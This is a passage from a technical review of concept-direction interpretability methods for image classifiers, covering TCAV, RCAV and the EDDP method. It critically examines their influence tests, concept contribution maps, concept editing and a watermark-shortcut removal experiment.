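$$\mathrm{CaCE} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(C = 1)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(C = 0)\big]$$

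The notation $do(C = 1)$ means adding the concept to a picture and changing nothing else. This is different from selecting pictures that already contain the concept, because those pictures may also differ from the others in other ways.

One test of the definition used pictures of a single bar. The class was the bar's orientation, horizontal or vertical, and the concept was its colour, red or green. In one dataset, 90 percent of horizontal bars and 10 percent of vertical bars were red. The network still learned to ignore colour, so the effect of changing it was zero, but the TCAV score was 1.0.

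Goyal and colleagues also pasted an object into photographs of bathrooms and showers, varying how often it appeared in each class. They chose these classes because the two look alike. With classes that were easier to tell apart, the network did not use the object to classify the photographs.

| Bathrooms with the object | Showers with the object | Effect of changing the image | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
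| 60% | 40% | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.69 | 1.00 |

TCAV ranks the four cases correctly but makes a weak effect look strong. Goyal and colleagues attribute this to the correlation between concept and class, which can distort the direction. Another possible cause is that TCAV counts signs, so a tiny but consistent slope is enough for a score of 1. RCAV also counts signs, so it could overstate a weak effect even with a perfect direction.

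There is usually no simple way to add or remove a concept in an ordinary photograph. Goyal and colleagues trained an image generator that takes the concept as an input and used it to make pairs of pictures that differ only in that concept. For the bathrooms and showers, one version of this method estimated an effect of 0.65, close to the true value of 0.69. Another version, which started from real pictures and generated only the changed copy, gave 0.35. The generator needs labels for the concept, and because it learns from pictures in which concepts occur together, generating a bicycle may also produce a car.

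The best evidence for RCAV comes from comparing its estimates with the effects of changing the images themselves. In the cancer experiment, Pfau and colleagues raised the contrast of cancerous tissue in the training images so that the network would learn to use contrast. They then changed the contrast of each test image by 3 percent and compared the effect on the prediction with RCAV's estimate for that image. In the layer they highlight, RCAV ordered 92 percent of pairs of images correctly, while TCAV ordered 45 percent correctly, which is no better than guessing. In three later layers, TCAV reached about 70 percent and RCAV between 83 and 91 percent. RCAV reached only 64 percent in an experiment with textures printed on pictures of clothes, where Pfau and colleagues found that the network didn't represent a change of texture along one consistent direction.

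These results support measuring influence by taking an actual step along the concept direction instead of using the slope. However, they concern the size of the change in single images, which the sensitivity score discards. The directions also came from labelled examples.

### Whether a filter and a signal vector belong together

CaCE requires knowing which concept to edit. The directions that Doumanoglou and colleagues find are unnamed at first, so the researchers use the filter to determine how the image changes. This is the dreaming-direction test described earlier, in which the activations moved roughly along the signal vector as the filter's reading rose.

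The matrix $J$ describes how the patch embedding $x$ responds to small changes in the pixels. The pixel change that raises $w^\top x$ fastest is proportional to $J^\top w$, and it moves the embedding along $J J^\top w$. The signal vector is proportional to $\Sigma_i w$, where $\Sigma_i$ is the covariance matrix of the patches that the detector selects. The test therefore checks whether $J J^\top$, which reflects the network's response to pixels, turns the filter $w$ in roughly the same direction as $\Sigma_i$, which reflects the natural variation among patches.

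If both matrices barely changed the filter's direction, the two directions would agree even though the signal vector added nothing beyond the filter itself, so the similarity between the dreaming direction and the filter would be a useful baseline. Signal vectors computed without subsampling use the same filters but a different covariance matrix, and they agree less with the dreaming directions. This comparison partly substitutes for the baseline because it shows that high similarity is not automatic.

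The examples were favourable. Doumanoglou and colleagues drew the 100 pairs only from detectors with an IoU above 0.04, and the images from each detector's most confident detections. Most ResNet18 detectors pass that cut-off, but the average IoU in EfficientNet is only about 0.03, so the EfficientNet test may cover better-than-average detectors.

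## What the constraint changed in trained networks

Doumanoglou and colleagues used these scores to compare sets of directions in the last convolutional layer of five networks: the scene classifier ResNet18, the action classifier ResNet50, and the ImageNet classifiers EfficientNet-b0, Inception-v3 and VGG16. For each network they learned sets of $3D/4$, $7D/8$ and $D$ directions, where $D$ is the number of channels in the layer. They learned the directions from Broden's images and used its labels only afterwards, to name and score the detectors. For ResNet50 they used Broden-Action, which adds 23,000 images and 210 labels for actions.

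Comparing EDDP-U and EDDP-C with older methods tests the whole approach. Differences between EDDP-U and EDDP-C can't be attributed to the constraint alone, because EDDP-C also adds the filter–signal orthogonality loss. Doumanoglou and colleagues also trained one version with only the constraint and one with only the loss, so the two effects can be separated.

### Comparison with PCA, NMF and single channels

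Each cell below gives the total match, diversity and mean sensitivity, in that order. Each set has seven eighths as many directions as the layer has channels, except in the single-channel column, where the set includes every channel and so has a small advantage in total match and diversity.

| Network | PCA | NMF | Single channels | EDDP-U | EDDP-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 18.1 / 5.6 / 0.73 | 31.8 / 18.2 / 0.69 | 34.6 / 18.7 / 0.69 | 47.5 / 32.1 / 0.59 | 46.3 / 31.3 / 0.61 |
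| EfficientNet | 42.3 / 2.7 / 0.95 | not applicable | 35.9 / 7.1 / 0.95 | 31.4 / 16.5 / 0.94 | 28.6 / 16.4 / 0.94 |
| Inception-v3 | 59.2 / 4.1 / 0.95 | 72.9 / 15.9 / 0.95 | 84.6 / 14.3 / 0.95 | 210.4 / 25.8 / 0.93 | 174.0 / 24.7 / 0.94 |
| VGG16 | 25.8 / 3.1 / 0.87 | 24.8 / 9.9 / 0.87 | 30.6 / 10.3 / 0.87 | 34.7 / 10.3 / 0.91 | 30.9 / 9.3 / 0.90 |
| ResNet50 | 65.8 / 3.6 / 0.88 | 77.0 / 19.0 / 0.85 | 90.4 / 16.6 / 0.85 | 162.9 / 34.2 / 0.85 | 113.9 / 36.7 / 0.84 |

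In ResNet18, Inception-v3 and ResNet50, both versions of the method match labelled concepts much better than the older methods do, and they match a larger number of different concepts. The results are less favourable in the other two networks.

PCA has the highest total match in EfficientNet, but its detectors are repetitive. Only 175 of the 1,120 pass the cut-off of 0.04, and they share 34 names, while EDDP-U has 225 passing detectors with 118 names. Tightening the limit on the margin loss raised EDDP-U's total match to 37.5, still below PCA's. More worryingly, about 80 percent of EDDP-U's detectors in this network fail the cut-off. Doumanoglou and colleagues show example images for some of the failing detectors in EDDP-C's full-size set, and many of those detectors seem to pick out one kind of thing, so missing labels may partly explain the failures.

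In VGG16, the method has little advantage over older methods. EDDP-C matches fewer distinct concepts than NMF, as does EDDP-U in the smallest set. More than half of EDDP-U's 448 detectors have object-part names, but they share only 13 such names. The method does better on the CLIP score, which needs no labels. In all five networks, including VGG16, its detectors select image crops that are more alike than those selected by any older method.

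Only EDDP learns its thresholds, so average precision, which doesn't depend on a single threshold, is fairer than precision for comparing it with the older methods. EDDP-U scores 0.53 in ResNet18 against 0.43 for NMF, and 0.58 in Inception-v3 against 0.32. In VGG16, EDDP-U scores 0.30 and NMF 0.31. EDDP-U's lead in ResNet18 and Inception-v3 therefore doesn't come from its learned thresholds.

NMF was also at a disadvantage because Doumanoglou and colleagues fitted it to averaged feature maps but scored its directions on the full maps. To keep the computation manageable, they averaged each map down to 2 by 2 positions. In ResNet18, this replaces 49 patch embeddings with four averages, which mixes small concepts together. A fairer test would fit NMF to a random sample of unaveraged patches.

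The comparison also lacks a set of random directions. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) cites earlier work in which random dictionaries reached automatic interpretability scores similar to those of learned ones. PCA's poor diversity shows that not every set of directions scores well here, but PCA isn't random, and a random set with the same thresholds would be a better baseline. With those reservations, it is fair for Doumanoglou and colleagues to claim that their method "often" scores substantially better than PCA and NMF on interpretability.

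### Separating the constraint from the orthogonality loss

The main evidence for the constraint is the signal vectors' influence on classes. The next table shows how many signal vectors have a significant influence on at least one class, and then the number of significant class–direction pairs. Each set has seven eighths as many directions as channels, which gives 1,120 in EfficientNet, 1,792 in ResNet50 and 448 in ResNet18.

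| Training | EfficientNet | ResNet50 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no loss based on predictions | 93 / 216 | 370 / 548 | 291 / 2,104 |
| UFM (this is EDDP-U) | 107 / 243 | 393 / 570 | 264 / 1,565 |
| CFM | 426 / 714 | 1,154 / 2,250 | 322 / 2,285 |
| UFM and orthogonality loss | 668 / 1,445 | 1,676 / 7,946 | 296 / 1,786 |
| CFM and orthogonality loss (this is EDDP-C) | 673 / 1,484 | 1,353 / 3,913 | 296 / 1,892 |

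Going from EDDP-U to EDDP-C multiplies the number of significant directions by more than six in EfficientNet and by more than three in ResNet50. It would be easy to credit the constraint with this. The changes in the number of significant pairs give a different picture:

| Change in training | EfficientNet | ResNet50 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UFM to CFM, without the orthogonality loss | +471 | +1,680 | +720 |
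| UFM to CFM, with the orthogonality loss | +39 | −4,033 | +106 |
| adding the orthogonality loss to UFM | +1,202 | +7,376 | +221 |
| adding the orthogonality loss to CFM | +770 | +1,663 | −393 |

Without the orthogonality loss, the constraint raises the count in all three networks, by a factor of 2.9 in EfficientNet, 3.9 in ResNet50 and 1.5 in ResNet18. When the loss is included, the constraint barely raises the count in EfficientNet and halves it in ResNet50.

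Without the constraint, the orthogonality loss produces 97 percent of EfficientNet's total gain from EDDP-U to EDDP-C and more than twice ResNet50's total gain. The constraint does more than the loss only in ResNet18, where using the constraint without the loss gives the best result.

Doumanoglou and colleagues conclude from their main comparison that the constrained version substantially increases influence. Their appendix reports all the combinations and notes the exception in ResNet50. It is more accurate to say that the constraint and the orthogonality loss each raise the counts when used alone, but that adding the constraint to the loss raises them little or not at all.

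The constraint and the orthogonality loss have similar effects, perhaps because both bring the signal vectors into training, so that the filters adjust to them. With UFM alone, Doumanoglou and colleagues compute the signal vectors only after training, from the finished filters. In EfficientNet and ResNet50, the big jump is between UFM alone and every combination that uses signal vectors during training. This suggests that learning filters and signal vectors together matters more than the route along which patches move.

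The algebra also suggests that the route shouldn't matter much at this size. Apart from the effect of the activation function, the two moves can differ only in dimensions perpendicular to every filter. With 448 filters in ResNet18, there are 64 such dimensions out of 512.

Some of the jump could also come from longer training. The last stage of training, which brings in the signal vectors, lasts 1,250 epochs for ResNet18 and 1,750 for EfficientNet. The published schedule describes this stage only for CFM with the orthogonality loss. If the sets that used UFM alone were trained without it, they had less training than the others.

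A simple control would show how much of the difference in influence comes from the constraint. UFM and CFM are identical when there are as many directions as channels, so any difference in that case must come from something else. Doumanoglou and colleagues trained direction sets of this size but report significance counts only for the smaller ones.

The ResNet18 results also show that a loss based on predictions doesn't always increase influence. UFM lowered the number of significant pairs from 2,104 to 1,565, and EDDP-C, with 1,892, also had fewer than the sets trained without such a loss. Of the four combinations, only CFM without the orthogonality loss did better than training without a prediction-based loss, and only by 9 percent.

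Differences of this size may not be reliable. The main text lists 304 directions and 1,692 pairs for EDDP-C in ResNet18, while the appendix lists 296 and 1,892. If 1,692 is the correct number of pairs, adding the constraint to the orthogonality loss would reduce influence in ResNet18 instead of increasing it. Each setting has a single reported result, with no spread over repeated runs. Repeating the ResNet18 runs would take little compute, since each stage of training took less than two hours on one graphics processor. The jumps in EfficientNet and ResNet50 are too large to dismiss as unreliable, but the order of the ResNet18 results could easily change.

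### More significant pairs, the same average

While these counts rose several times over, the mean sensitivity barely moved:

| Training | EfficientNet | ResNet50 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UFM | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| CFM | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| UFM and orthogonality loss | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| CFM and orthogonality loss | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.61 |

The two results are compatible. ResNet18 has 163,520 class–direction pairs, and the constraint alone made 720 more of them significant. Even if the sensitivity of all 720 had risen from 0 to 1, the average over all pairs would have risen by only 0.004. So the constraint may have made a few pairs more influential, but it didn't make signal vectors more influential in general.

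The count could also rise without any change in the signal vectors' influence. A pair is significant only if its influence exceeds that of all 100 noise directions. Doumanoglou and colleagues build these directions separately for each detector by shuffling that detector's decisions. A different set of detectors therefore has different noise directions, and if those are less influential, more pairs pass.

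This matters most in EfficientNet, where the average sensitivity is close to the maximum of 1. If a single noise direction reaches exactly 1 or −1 for some class, no signal vector can beat it, and the pair can't be significant however strong the influence is. This seems to happen often. The test images came from a 300-class subset of ImageNet, which gives 336,000 pairs. About 3,300 of them would pass by chance if the signal vectors were no different from noise and ties never occurred, but the highest count in EfficientNet is 1,484.

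The EfficientNet counts may therefore depend largely on how many noise directions reach the maximum. Pfau and colleagues, who designed the test, suggest choosing settings that minimize the variation in the noise directions' sensitivities. Publishing the distribution of those sensitivities for each of the four combinations would show whether the signal vectors became stronger or the noise became weaker. A shorter step would also help, because fewer sensitivities would reach the maximum.

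### Training and testing along the same directions

CFM moves patches along the signal vectors during training, and the influence test moves patches along the same vectors, so a set trained with CFM has in a sense been trained for the test.

The training objective combines all the signal vectors and rewards uncertainty, whereas the test uses one vector and one class at a time. Training also uses images from Broden, while the test uses validation images from the dataset on which the network was trained. CFM can't set the signal vectors directly. In the published pseudocode, each training step computes them from the filters' readings and the activations, so only the filters and thresholds are free to change.

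The combination of UFM with the orthogonality loss provides the best evidence against circularity as the main explanation. This combination never moves a patch along a signal vector during training, so its results can't have come from training on the manipulation used in the test. Yet it has almost as many significant pairs as EDDP-C in EfficientNet and twice as many as EDDP-C in ResNet50. Circularity could still explain the smaller gain from CFM alone, for which there is no such control.

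Other methods that train concepts on the network's output have a similar problem. *FACE* (2025) adds to NMF a requirement that the concept-based activations and the network's predictions agree. This is a sensible way to choose among the many factorisations that fit the activations equally well, but a high agreement score afterwards mostly shows that the training worked.

A more independent test of both methods would change the pictures instead of the activations, as Goyal and colleagues did when they pasted objects into photographs of bathrooms. If adding a bed to a picture changes the network's prediction in the same way as moving the activations along the signal vector for "bed", that is evidence for the vector's meaning regardless of how it was trained.

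### The cost in interpretability

In ResNet50, EDDP-C's greater influence seems to come at a high price. With 1,792 directions, the total match is 162.9 for EDDP-U and 113.9 for EDDP-C, a drop of 30 percent. The four combinations show where the drop comes from. These are the total match scores in all five networks, again for sets with seven eighths as many directions as channels:

| Network | UFM | CFM | UFM and orthogonality loss | CFM and orthogonality loss |
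|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 47.5 | 45.2 | 47.6 | 46.3 |
| EfficientNet | 31.4 | 29.8 | 29.5 | 28.6 |
| Inception-v3 | 210.4 | 208.6 | 173.2 | 174.0 |
| VGG16 | 34.7 | 32.2 | 26.7 | 30.9 |
| ResNet50 | 162.9 | 164.8 | 109.4 | 113.9 |

The orthogonality loss accounts for the whole drop in ResNet50 and Inception-v3. In ResNet50, adding this loss lowers the result by about 50 points with either kind of manipulation, while adding the constraint raises it by a few points. In VGG16, the constraint offsets half of the drop from the orthogonality loss.

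The loss usually lowers the total match more in larger sets of directions. With UFM in ResNet50, the reduction is 26 percent for 1,536 directions, 33 percent for 1,792 and 42 percent for 2,048. This makes sense geometrically, because every added direction leaves each filter less room to fit the clusters. In ResNet18, however, the loss barely lowers the match at any size, so geometry can't be the full explanation.

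In ResNet50, EDDP-C has a lower total match but higher diversity, at 36.7 compared with 34.2. Fewer of its detectors pass the cut-off (1,195 instead of 1,555), but they cover slightly more distinct concepts (295 instead of 283). Someone who wants a broad inventory of what the network represents might prefer it. The improvement in diversity again comes from the orthogonality loss, because CFM alone lowers diversity to 30.6.

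Nothing in the table above shows that moving patches along the signal vectors makes detectors match labels less well. CFM scored 2 to 10 percent lower in the full-size sets, where the constraint can't have an effect, so differences of this size can arise without it. In the sets with seven eighths as many directions, again without the orthogonality loss, CFM's scores ranged from 7 percent lower to 1 percent higher.

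The drop in ResNet50's diversity is more likely to be a real effect. CFM alone lowers diversity by about 10 percent in both smaller sets and by less than 1 percent in the full-size set, which is the pattern the algebra predicts. But the other four networks don't show this pattern clearly.

### Comparison with directions learned from labels

Doumanoglou and colleagues compared the method with what labels can achieve by training supervised detectors for ResNet18, using the procedure from Interpretable Basis Decomposition. They trained one detector for each concept name assigned to EDDP-C's 512 detectors. They also tried two ways of improving EDDP-C's detectors after training. One merges all detectors with the same name, so a patch counts if any of them selects it. The other keeps the filters but uses the labels to choose better thresholds.

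| Detectors | Precision | Recall | Average precision | Clusters per patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| supervised | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 3.08 |
| EDDP-C | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 1.28 |
| EDDP-C, same names merged | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.53 | not reported |
| EDDP-C, thresholds from labels | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.47 | not reported |

When an EDDP-C detector selects a patch, it is right almost as often as a supervised detector, but it misses 80 percent of the patches that contain the concept. Doumanoglou and colleagues suggest that the sparsity loss causes these misses. The supervised detectors place each patch in about three clusters on average, and the sparsity loss discourages this even when all three labels are correct.

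Choosing the thresholds with labels doubles the recall, which supports their explanation. It also lowers the precision to 0.60, so strict thresholds are only part of the problem. The gap in average precision, 0.47 against 0.77, doesn't depend on the thresholds, so the filters themselves must be worse at ranking patches by how likely they are to contain the named concept.

Merging detectors that share a name also has mixed results. Recall rises because the detectors select different patches, but their overlaps with the labelled regions add up to 30.8 after merging, compared with 37.0 if we keep only the best detector for each name. The additional detectors evidently bring in many patches that don't have the label. If two detectors are called "bed", one of them may detect something that Broden has no word for, such as patterned fabric, and "bed" was the closest available name.

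The comparison favours the supervised detectors because they learned from the same kind of labels used for scoring. Their results are best read as an upper limit on what linear detectors can do in this layer.

For the encoding directions, Doumanoglou and colleagues compared EDDP-C's signal vectors with the pattern-CAVs of Pahde and colleagues, computed for the same names. For each name and class, they counted the pattern-CAV as more influential if its sensitivity was further from zero than that of the signal vectors with that name, at a significance threshold of $0.05/N$, where $N$ is the number of those signal vectors. The pattern-CAV was more influential in 34 percent of cases. Because this is less than half, they concluded that pattern-CAVs are less influential than signal vectors.

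But 50 percent is the wrong point of comparison. The p-value is the share of the $N$ signal vectors that do at least as well as the pattern-CAV, so it can only be a multiple of $1/N$. It is below $0.05/N$ only when it is zero, which means that the pattern-CAV has to beat *every* signal vector with the same name. If all the directions were equally influential and there were no ties, the pattern-CAV would come first with a probability of

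$$\frac{1}{N+1}$$

If pattern-CAVs and signal vectors were equally influential, the pattern-CAV would rank first 50 percent of the time for a name with one signal vector, 33 percent for two and 25 percent for three. The 512 detectors have roughly 270 names, or about 1.9 signal vectors per name, so the pattern-CAV would rank first for at least about 35 percent of names if there were no ties. Ties count against the pattern-CAV and would lower that figure. The result of 34 percent is therefore about what we'd expect from equal influence.

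### Whether interpretability and influence pull apart

Doumanoglou and colleagues see a broader pattern in these results, in which more interpretable sets of directions influence the network less. In ResNet18, PCA is the least interpretable method and has the highest mean sensitivity, at 0.73. NMF and single channels are in the middle on both measures, and the two versions of EDDP are the most interpretable and have the lowest mean sensitivity. They also interpret the comparison with pattern-CAVs as an example of this pattern, but that interpretation is wrong if the two kinds of direction are equally influential.

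The other networks give the pattern little support. In EfficientNet and Inception-v3, all methods have a mean sensitivity between 0.93 and 0.95, and nearly every direction scores close to the maximum, so the score can hardly separate them. In ResNet50, PCA scores slightly higher than the other methods, which score about the same even though NMF and EDDP-U differ greatly in interpretability. VGG16 shows the opposite pattern, since EDDP-U has both the highest total match and the highest mean sensitivity.

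Their explanation for the pattern doesn't hold when only pooling and a linear head follow the layer. They suggest that a less interpretable direction might mix several concepts and so affect many classes, while an interpretable one might affect only a few and get a lower average. But suppose a direction raises the logit of "bedroom" and leaves all other logits unchanged. In every image, a step along it raises the probability of "bedroom" and lowers the probability of every other class, because probabilities add up to one. The sensitivity is then 1 for "bedroom" and −1 for all other classes, so a direction that raises only one logit gets the highest possible mean sensitivity.

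A direction gets a low score when its effect on a class depends on which other classes have high probability. For example, more "bed" might make "bedroom" more likely relative to "living room" but less likely relative to "hotel room". The mean sensitivity for "bedroom" could then be close to zero, even though the network relies heavily on beds to recognise bedrooms. Several similar classes share many of the concepts that people find meaningful, so mean sensitivity may undervalue these concepts.

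Some ablation results also go against a general trade-off. In ResNet18, CFM without the orthogonality loss has both higher diversity (31.1 compared with 29.0) and more significant pairs than training without any prediction-based loss.

All these comparisons are between whole sets of directions, which differ in many ways besides interpretability. Comparing individual directions within one set would be a more direct test. Each detector already has an overlap with its label, and each signal vector has a sensitivity for every class, so correlating the two would show whether the clearest concepts in a network are the least influential.

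## Explaining and editing predictions with direction pairs

RCAV describes how a class responds to a concept across many images. Doumanoglou and colleagues combine the two directions to explain a single prediction, such as why a network classified a particular photograph as a baseball field, and to show where in the photograph the evidence is. The encoding direction gives the effect of a concept on the class, and the filter gives the amount of the concept at each position.

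### Concept Contribution Maps

The explanation compares the image with an undecided baseline, which is the image's own feature map after a full CFM step and ReLU. If $\ell_k^0$ is the baseline's logit for class $k$, the quantity to explain is $\ell_k - \ell_k^0$. Concept $i$ at position $p$ contributes

$$\phi_{p,i} = u_k^\top \hat s_i\,\big(d_{p,i} - d^0_{p,i}\big)$$

where $d_{p,i} = w_i^\top x_p - b_i$ is the reading relative to the threshold in the image, and $d^0_{p,i}$ is the same quantity in the baseline. The first factor is global. It gives the change in the class logit per unit of the concept and is the same for every image. The second factor is local and depends on the patch. A Concept Contribution Map is a heat map of these values over all positions, for one concept and one class.

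A region can be bright because it lacks the concept. If the global factor is negative and the patch has less of the concept than the baseline, the product is positive, so the absence of the concept counts in favour of the class.

Interpretable Basis Decomposition also splits a logit by concept, but it uses only filters. In the two-dimensional example with the concept direction $(1, 0)$, the filter $(1, -1)$ and the class vector $(0, -1)$, it attributed 1.5 points of the logit to the concept, although adding the concept leaves the logit unchanged. With direction pairs, the global factor is $(0,-1)^\top(1,0) = 0$, so the contribution is correctly zero.

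The accuracy of the result depends on the signal vector, though. Suppose the estimate is $(2, 1)$, which contains some of the distractor. The global factor becomes $-1$. In the patch $(5, 2)$, the reading exceeds the threshold of 1 by 2, so the concept contributes $-2$. The baseline is now $(1, 0)$, with a logit of 0, and the patch has a logit of $-2$. The contribution accounts for the whole difference between the logits, but the explanation is still wrong because the concept has no effect on the class.

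The maps also explain the logit of one class without comparing it to the logits of other classes. A concept that adds 3 to every logit therefore gets a large contribution, even though it changes no probability. Replacing $u_k$ with $u_k - u_j$ would fix this by showing what raises the logit of class $k$ relative to that of another chosen class $j$.

### The four parts of the logit

In a trained network the maps alone don't add up to $\ell_k - \ell_k^0$. Writing $g_i$ for the global factor $u_k^\top \hat s_i$, the full split is

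$$\ell_k - \ell_k^0 = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_p\Big[\sum_i g_i\, d_{p,i}\Big]}_{\text{sample}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_p\Big[\sum_i g_i\, d^0_{p,i}\Big]}_{\text{baseline}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_p\Big[\sum_i g_i \big((v_{p,i} - d_{p,i}) - (v^0_{p,i} - d^0_{p,i})\big)\Big]}_{\text{correction}} + \text{residual}$$

where $v_{p,i}$ and $v^0_{p,i}$ are the coefficients of the CFM step for the image and for the baseline.

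Without ReLU, the baseline part would be zero. ReLU can move patches off some of the thresholds, leaving the baseline with slightly too much of some concepts and too little of others.

The correction compensates for overlap between concepts. Suppose each unit of grass raises the reading of the "sky" detector by 0.1, and a patch's readings are 3 above the threshold for grass and 0.2 above the threshold for sky. Grass accounts for 0.3 of the sky reading, so the CFM coefficient for sky is $0.2 - 0.3 = -0.1$. If sky supports the class and the baseline parts are zero, sky's contribution to the prediction is positive in the map but negative after the correction. If no filter responded to the signal vectors of other concepts, the readings would equal the coefficients and the correction would be zero.

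Computing the residual requires applying CFM a second time, to the baseline. The residual is the remaining difference between the two end points, weighted by the class vector. Both end points lie on all the thresholds, so no detector can distinguish them, and Doumanoglou and colleagues leave the residual unexplained.

### A baseball field

The main example is a photograph that ResNet18 correctly classified as a baseball field, explained using 512 direction pairs from EDDP-C. The class logit was 19.7, the baseline's logit was 0.0003 and the residual was 0.28, so the concepts and the correction together account for almost 99 percent of the difference between the two logits.

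The small residual is weak evidence for the explanation because ResNet18's last convolutional layer has 512 channels. With as many independent directions as channels, CFM sends every patch to the same point, so the two end points coincide and the residual should be exactly zero, even for 512 random pairs. The reported 0.28 probably comes from numerically inverting a nearly singular matrix. A small residual would be more informative for a set with fewer directions than channels.

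The concepts that contributed most were "batter's box" and "baseball stadium", along with the absence of "train" and "forest road". The first two are Broden scene labels that nearly restate the class. The absence of a forest road is reasonable evidence because it helps rule out other outdoor scenes.

The role of a train's absence is more doubtful. The correction changed the sign of the contribution for eight of the seventeen concepts that Doumanoglou and colleagues name: train, sky, wall, airplane, pool table, highway, volleyball court and one of two "grass" directions. One of these eight is among the four concepts they present as most important.

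They point out that for five of the eight, including "train", the image and the baseline differed only slightly before the correction. A small difference is easy to reverse, as in the sky example. It also means that nearly all of the large contribution from "train" comes from the correction, which reflects overlaps with other directions, not how much the picture looks like a train.

The heat maps leave out the correction, but the number printed above each map includes it. If the correction flips a concept's sign, one therefore indicates that the concept helped and the other that it hurt. The map is most reliable when the correction is small compared with the difference between image and baseline, as it may be for the batter's box. A smaller set of directions might need less correction, because each filter would have fewer signal vectors to avoid.

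### Overwriting a concept

The same pair of directions can change how much of a concept a patch contains. Let $z^*$ be the reading the patch should have afterwards. The edit is

$$x' = x + (z^* - w_i^\top x)\,\hat s_i$$

Since $w_i^\top \hat s_i = 1$, the new reading is exactly $z^*$. The step follows the signal vector, and the filter determines its size. The target $z^*$ can be the average reading of patches with the concept, the average of patches without it, or an extreme reading, high or low.

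Doumanoglou and colleagues tried this on a photograph that ResNet18 classified as a driveway with 69 percent confidence. They removed one concept from the patches where the detectors had found it, then added another in the same place.

| Edit | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| none | driveway | 69% |
| road removed | driveway | 30.5% |
| road replaced by building | apartment building | 22% |
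| building removed | driveway | 70.4% |
| building replaced by airplane | runway | 57% |

The results make sense. Removing the road more than halves the network's confidence that the picture shows a driveway, while removing the building barely changes it. A paved strip with an airplane beside it suggests a runway. The 22 percent confidence for the apartment building is low but far above the 0.3 percent that each of the 365 classes would get if all were equally likely.

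Still, this evidence comes from one photograph and two replacements, with no comparison to edits along filters or random directions. Doumanoglou and colleagues also used extreme targets. They removed a concept by setting its reading to the lowest 0.005 percent of readings in Broden's training images, about one patch in 20,000, and added one by using the highest 0.005 percent. A reading that low may mean more than "no road", because an imperfect filter's readings are lowest on patches with a lot of whatever it subtracts. Large steps also magnify overlaps. For example, if a unit of airplane raises the reading for "sky" by 0.05, a step of 20 units raises it by a full unit.

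### Removing a watermark

In a more controlled experiment, Doumanoglou and colleagues trained a small network with five convolutional layers, each with 16 channels, to classify pictures of chess pieces as bishops, knights or rooks. They had 210 pictures and used 70 percent for training. They printed the word "rook" in the top left corner of half of the training pictures of rooks.

The network learned the shortcut. It classified 93 percent of unmarked test pictures correctly, but when every test picture had the watermark, it labeled them all as rooks and its accuracy fell to 34 percent.

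Doumanoglou and colleagues then ran EDDP-C with six directions on the training pictures. One of the six detectors picked out the watermark with an IoU of 0.85. Moving along its signal vector always raised the probability of "rook" and lowered the other two. The signal vector had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with a pattern-CAV for the watermark, so the method had found nearly the same direction without labels.

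To correct the network, they left its weights alone and edited each patch in the last convolutional layer:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - m k\, \hat s), \qquad m = \sigma(w^\top x - b)$$

They chose $k$ so that a full step would lower the reading to the average for patches without the watermark. The factor $m$ is near 1 where the detector clearly finds the watermark and near 0 where it clearly doesn't, so unmarked patches barely change. They then repeated the edit with the same $k$ but with other directions in place of $\hat s$.

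| Direction subtracted | Accuracy on marked pictures |
|---|---|
| none | 34% |
| signal vector | 65% |
| filter | 34% |
| random, nine of ten trials | 34% |
| random, remaining trial | 49% |

Accuracy on unmarked pictures fell by only one point, to 92 percent, with the signal vector.

This is the work's most direct test of the difference between reading and writing directions. The comparison of EDDP-U with EDDP-C changed the filters, thresholds and signal vectors together. This test changes only the direction of the edit and keeps the network, pictures and detector the same. It measures the number of correct answers, which doesn't depend on a sensitivity score or on Broden's labels. If filters could serve as writing directions, subtracting the filter should have helped.

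The comparison with the filter isn't quite fair, however. Subtracting $k\hat s$ lowers the reading by $k$, but subtracting $kw$ lowers it by $k\lVert w\rVert^2$, which can be far too much or too little. Subtracting $k w / \lVert w \rVert^2$ would be fair because it lowers the reading by exactly $k$, and it is the step that UFM takes for a single detector. Accuracy is also a coarse measure. A direction could reduce the lead of "rook" in every picture and still score 34 percent if "rook" stayed ahead, so reporting the change in the logits as well would help.

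The correction is also incomplete. The corrected network classified 95 percent of unmarked bishops correctly, but it still misclassified 30 percent of marked bishops as rooks and 20 percent as knights. One reason may be the factor $m$. If a reading is 1 above the threshold, $m$ is 0.73, so the edit removes only 73 percent of what it should. The bishops misclassified as knights suggest that the edit or the watermark also disturbs other features.

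The test used only about 63 pictures, so the gain of 31 points amounts to roughly 20 pictures, and the one-point loss on unmarked pictures could be a single picture. It covered one network with three classes and one artificial watermark that always appeared in the same place. The experiment also didn't include signal vectors from EDDP-U, so it supports editing along signal vectors but doesn't show that training with CFM produces better ones.

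A watermark is probably also an easy concept to find. Lampinen and colleagues trained a network to report the value of one input, which is a simple feature, and whether the sum of four other inputs was odd, which is a harder one. The network learned both perfectly, but the first two principal components of its activations separated the inputs only by the simple feature. A method that clusters activations might likewise find a watermark more easily than a subtle shortcut that matters just as much to the prediction.

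### Correcting larger networks

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) had already used concept directions to remove shortcuts from much larger networks in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*. Earlier work had named such shortcuts after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language. Their method, Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), first uses SpRAy to cluster heat maps of what the network relied on in each image, which helps find suspicious patterns such as a watermark. It then fits a CAV to the pattern and uses it in one of two ways. P-ClArC removes the artifact's direction from the activations and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. A-ClArC adds the artifact to examples of *all* classes and continues training, so that the artifact no longer helps to predict any one class.

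Anders and colleagues also distinguish such shortcuts from deliberately planted backdoors, which override everything else in the picture. Natural shortcuts nearly always appear alongside real evidence for the class and influence the prediction less. The chess watermark acted more like a backdoor, since it made the model classify every bishop and knight as a rook. Such a strong effect makes a successful correction easy to measure, but natural shortcuts may be harder to detect and remove.

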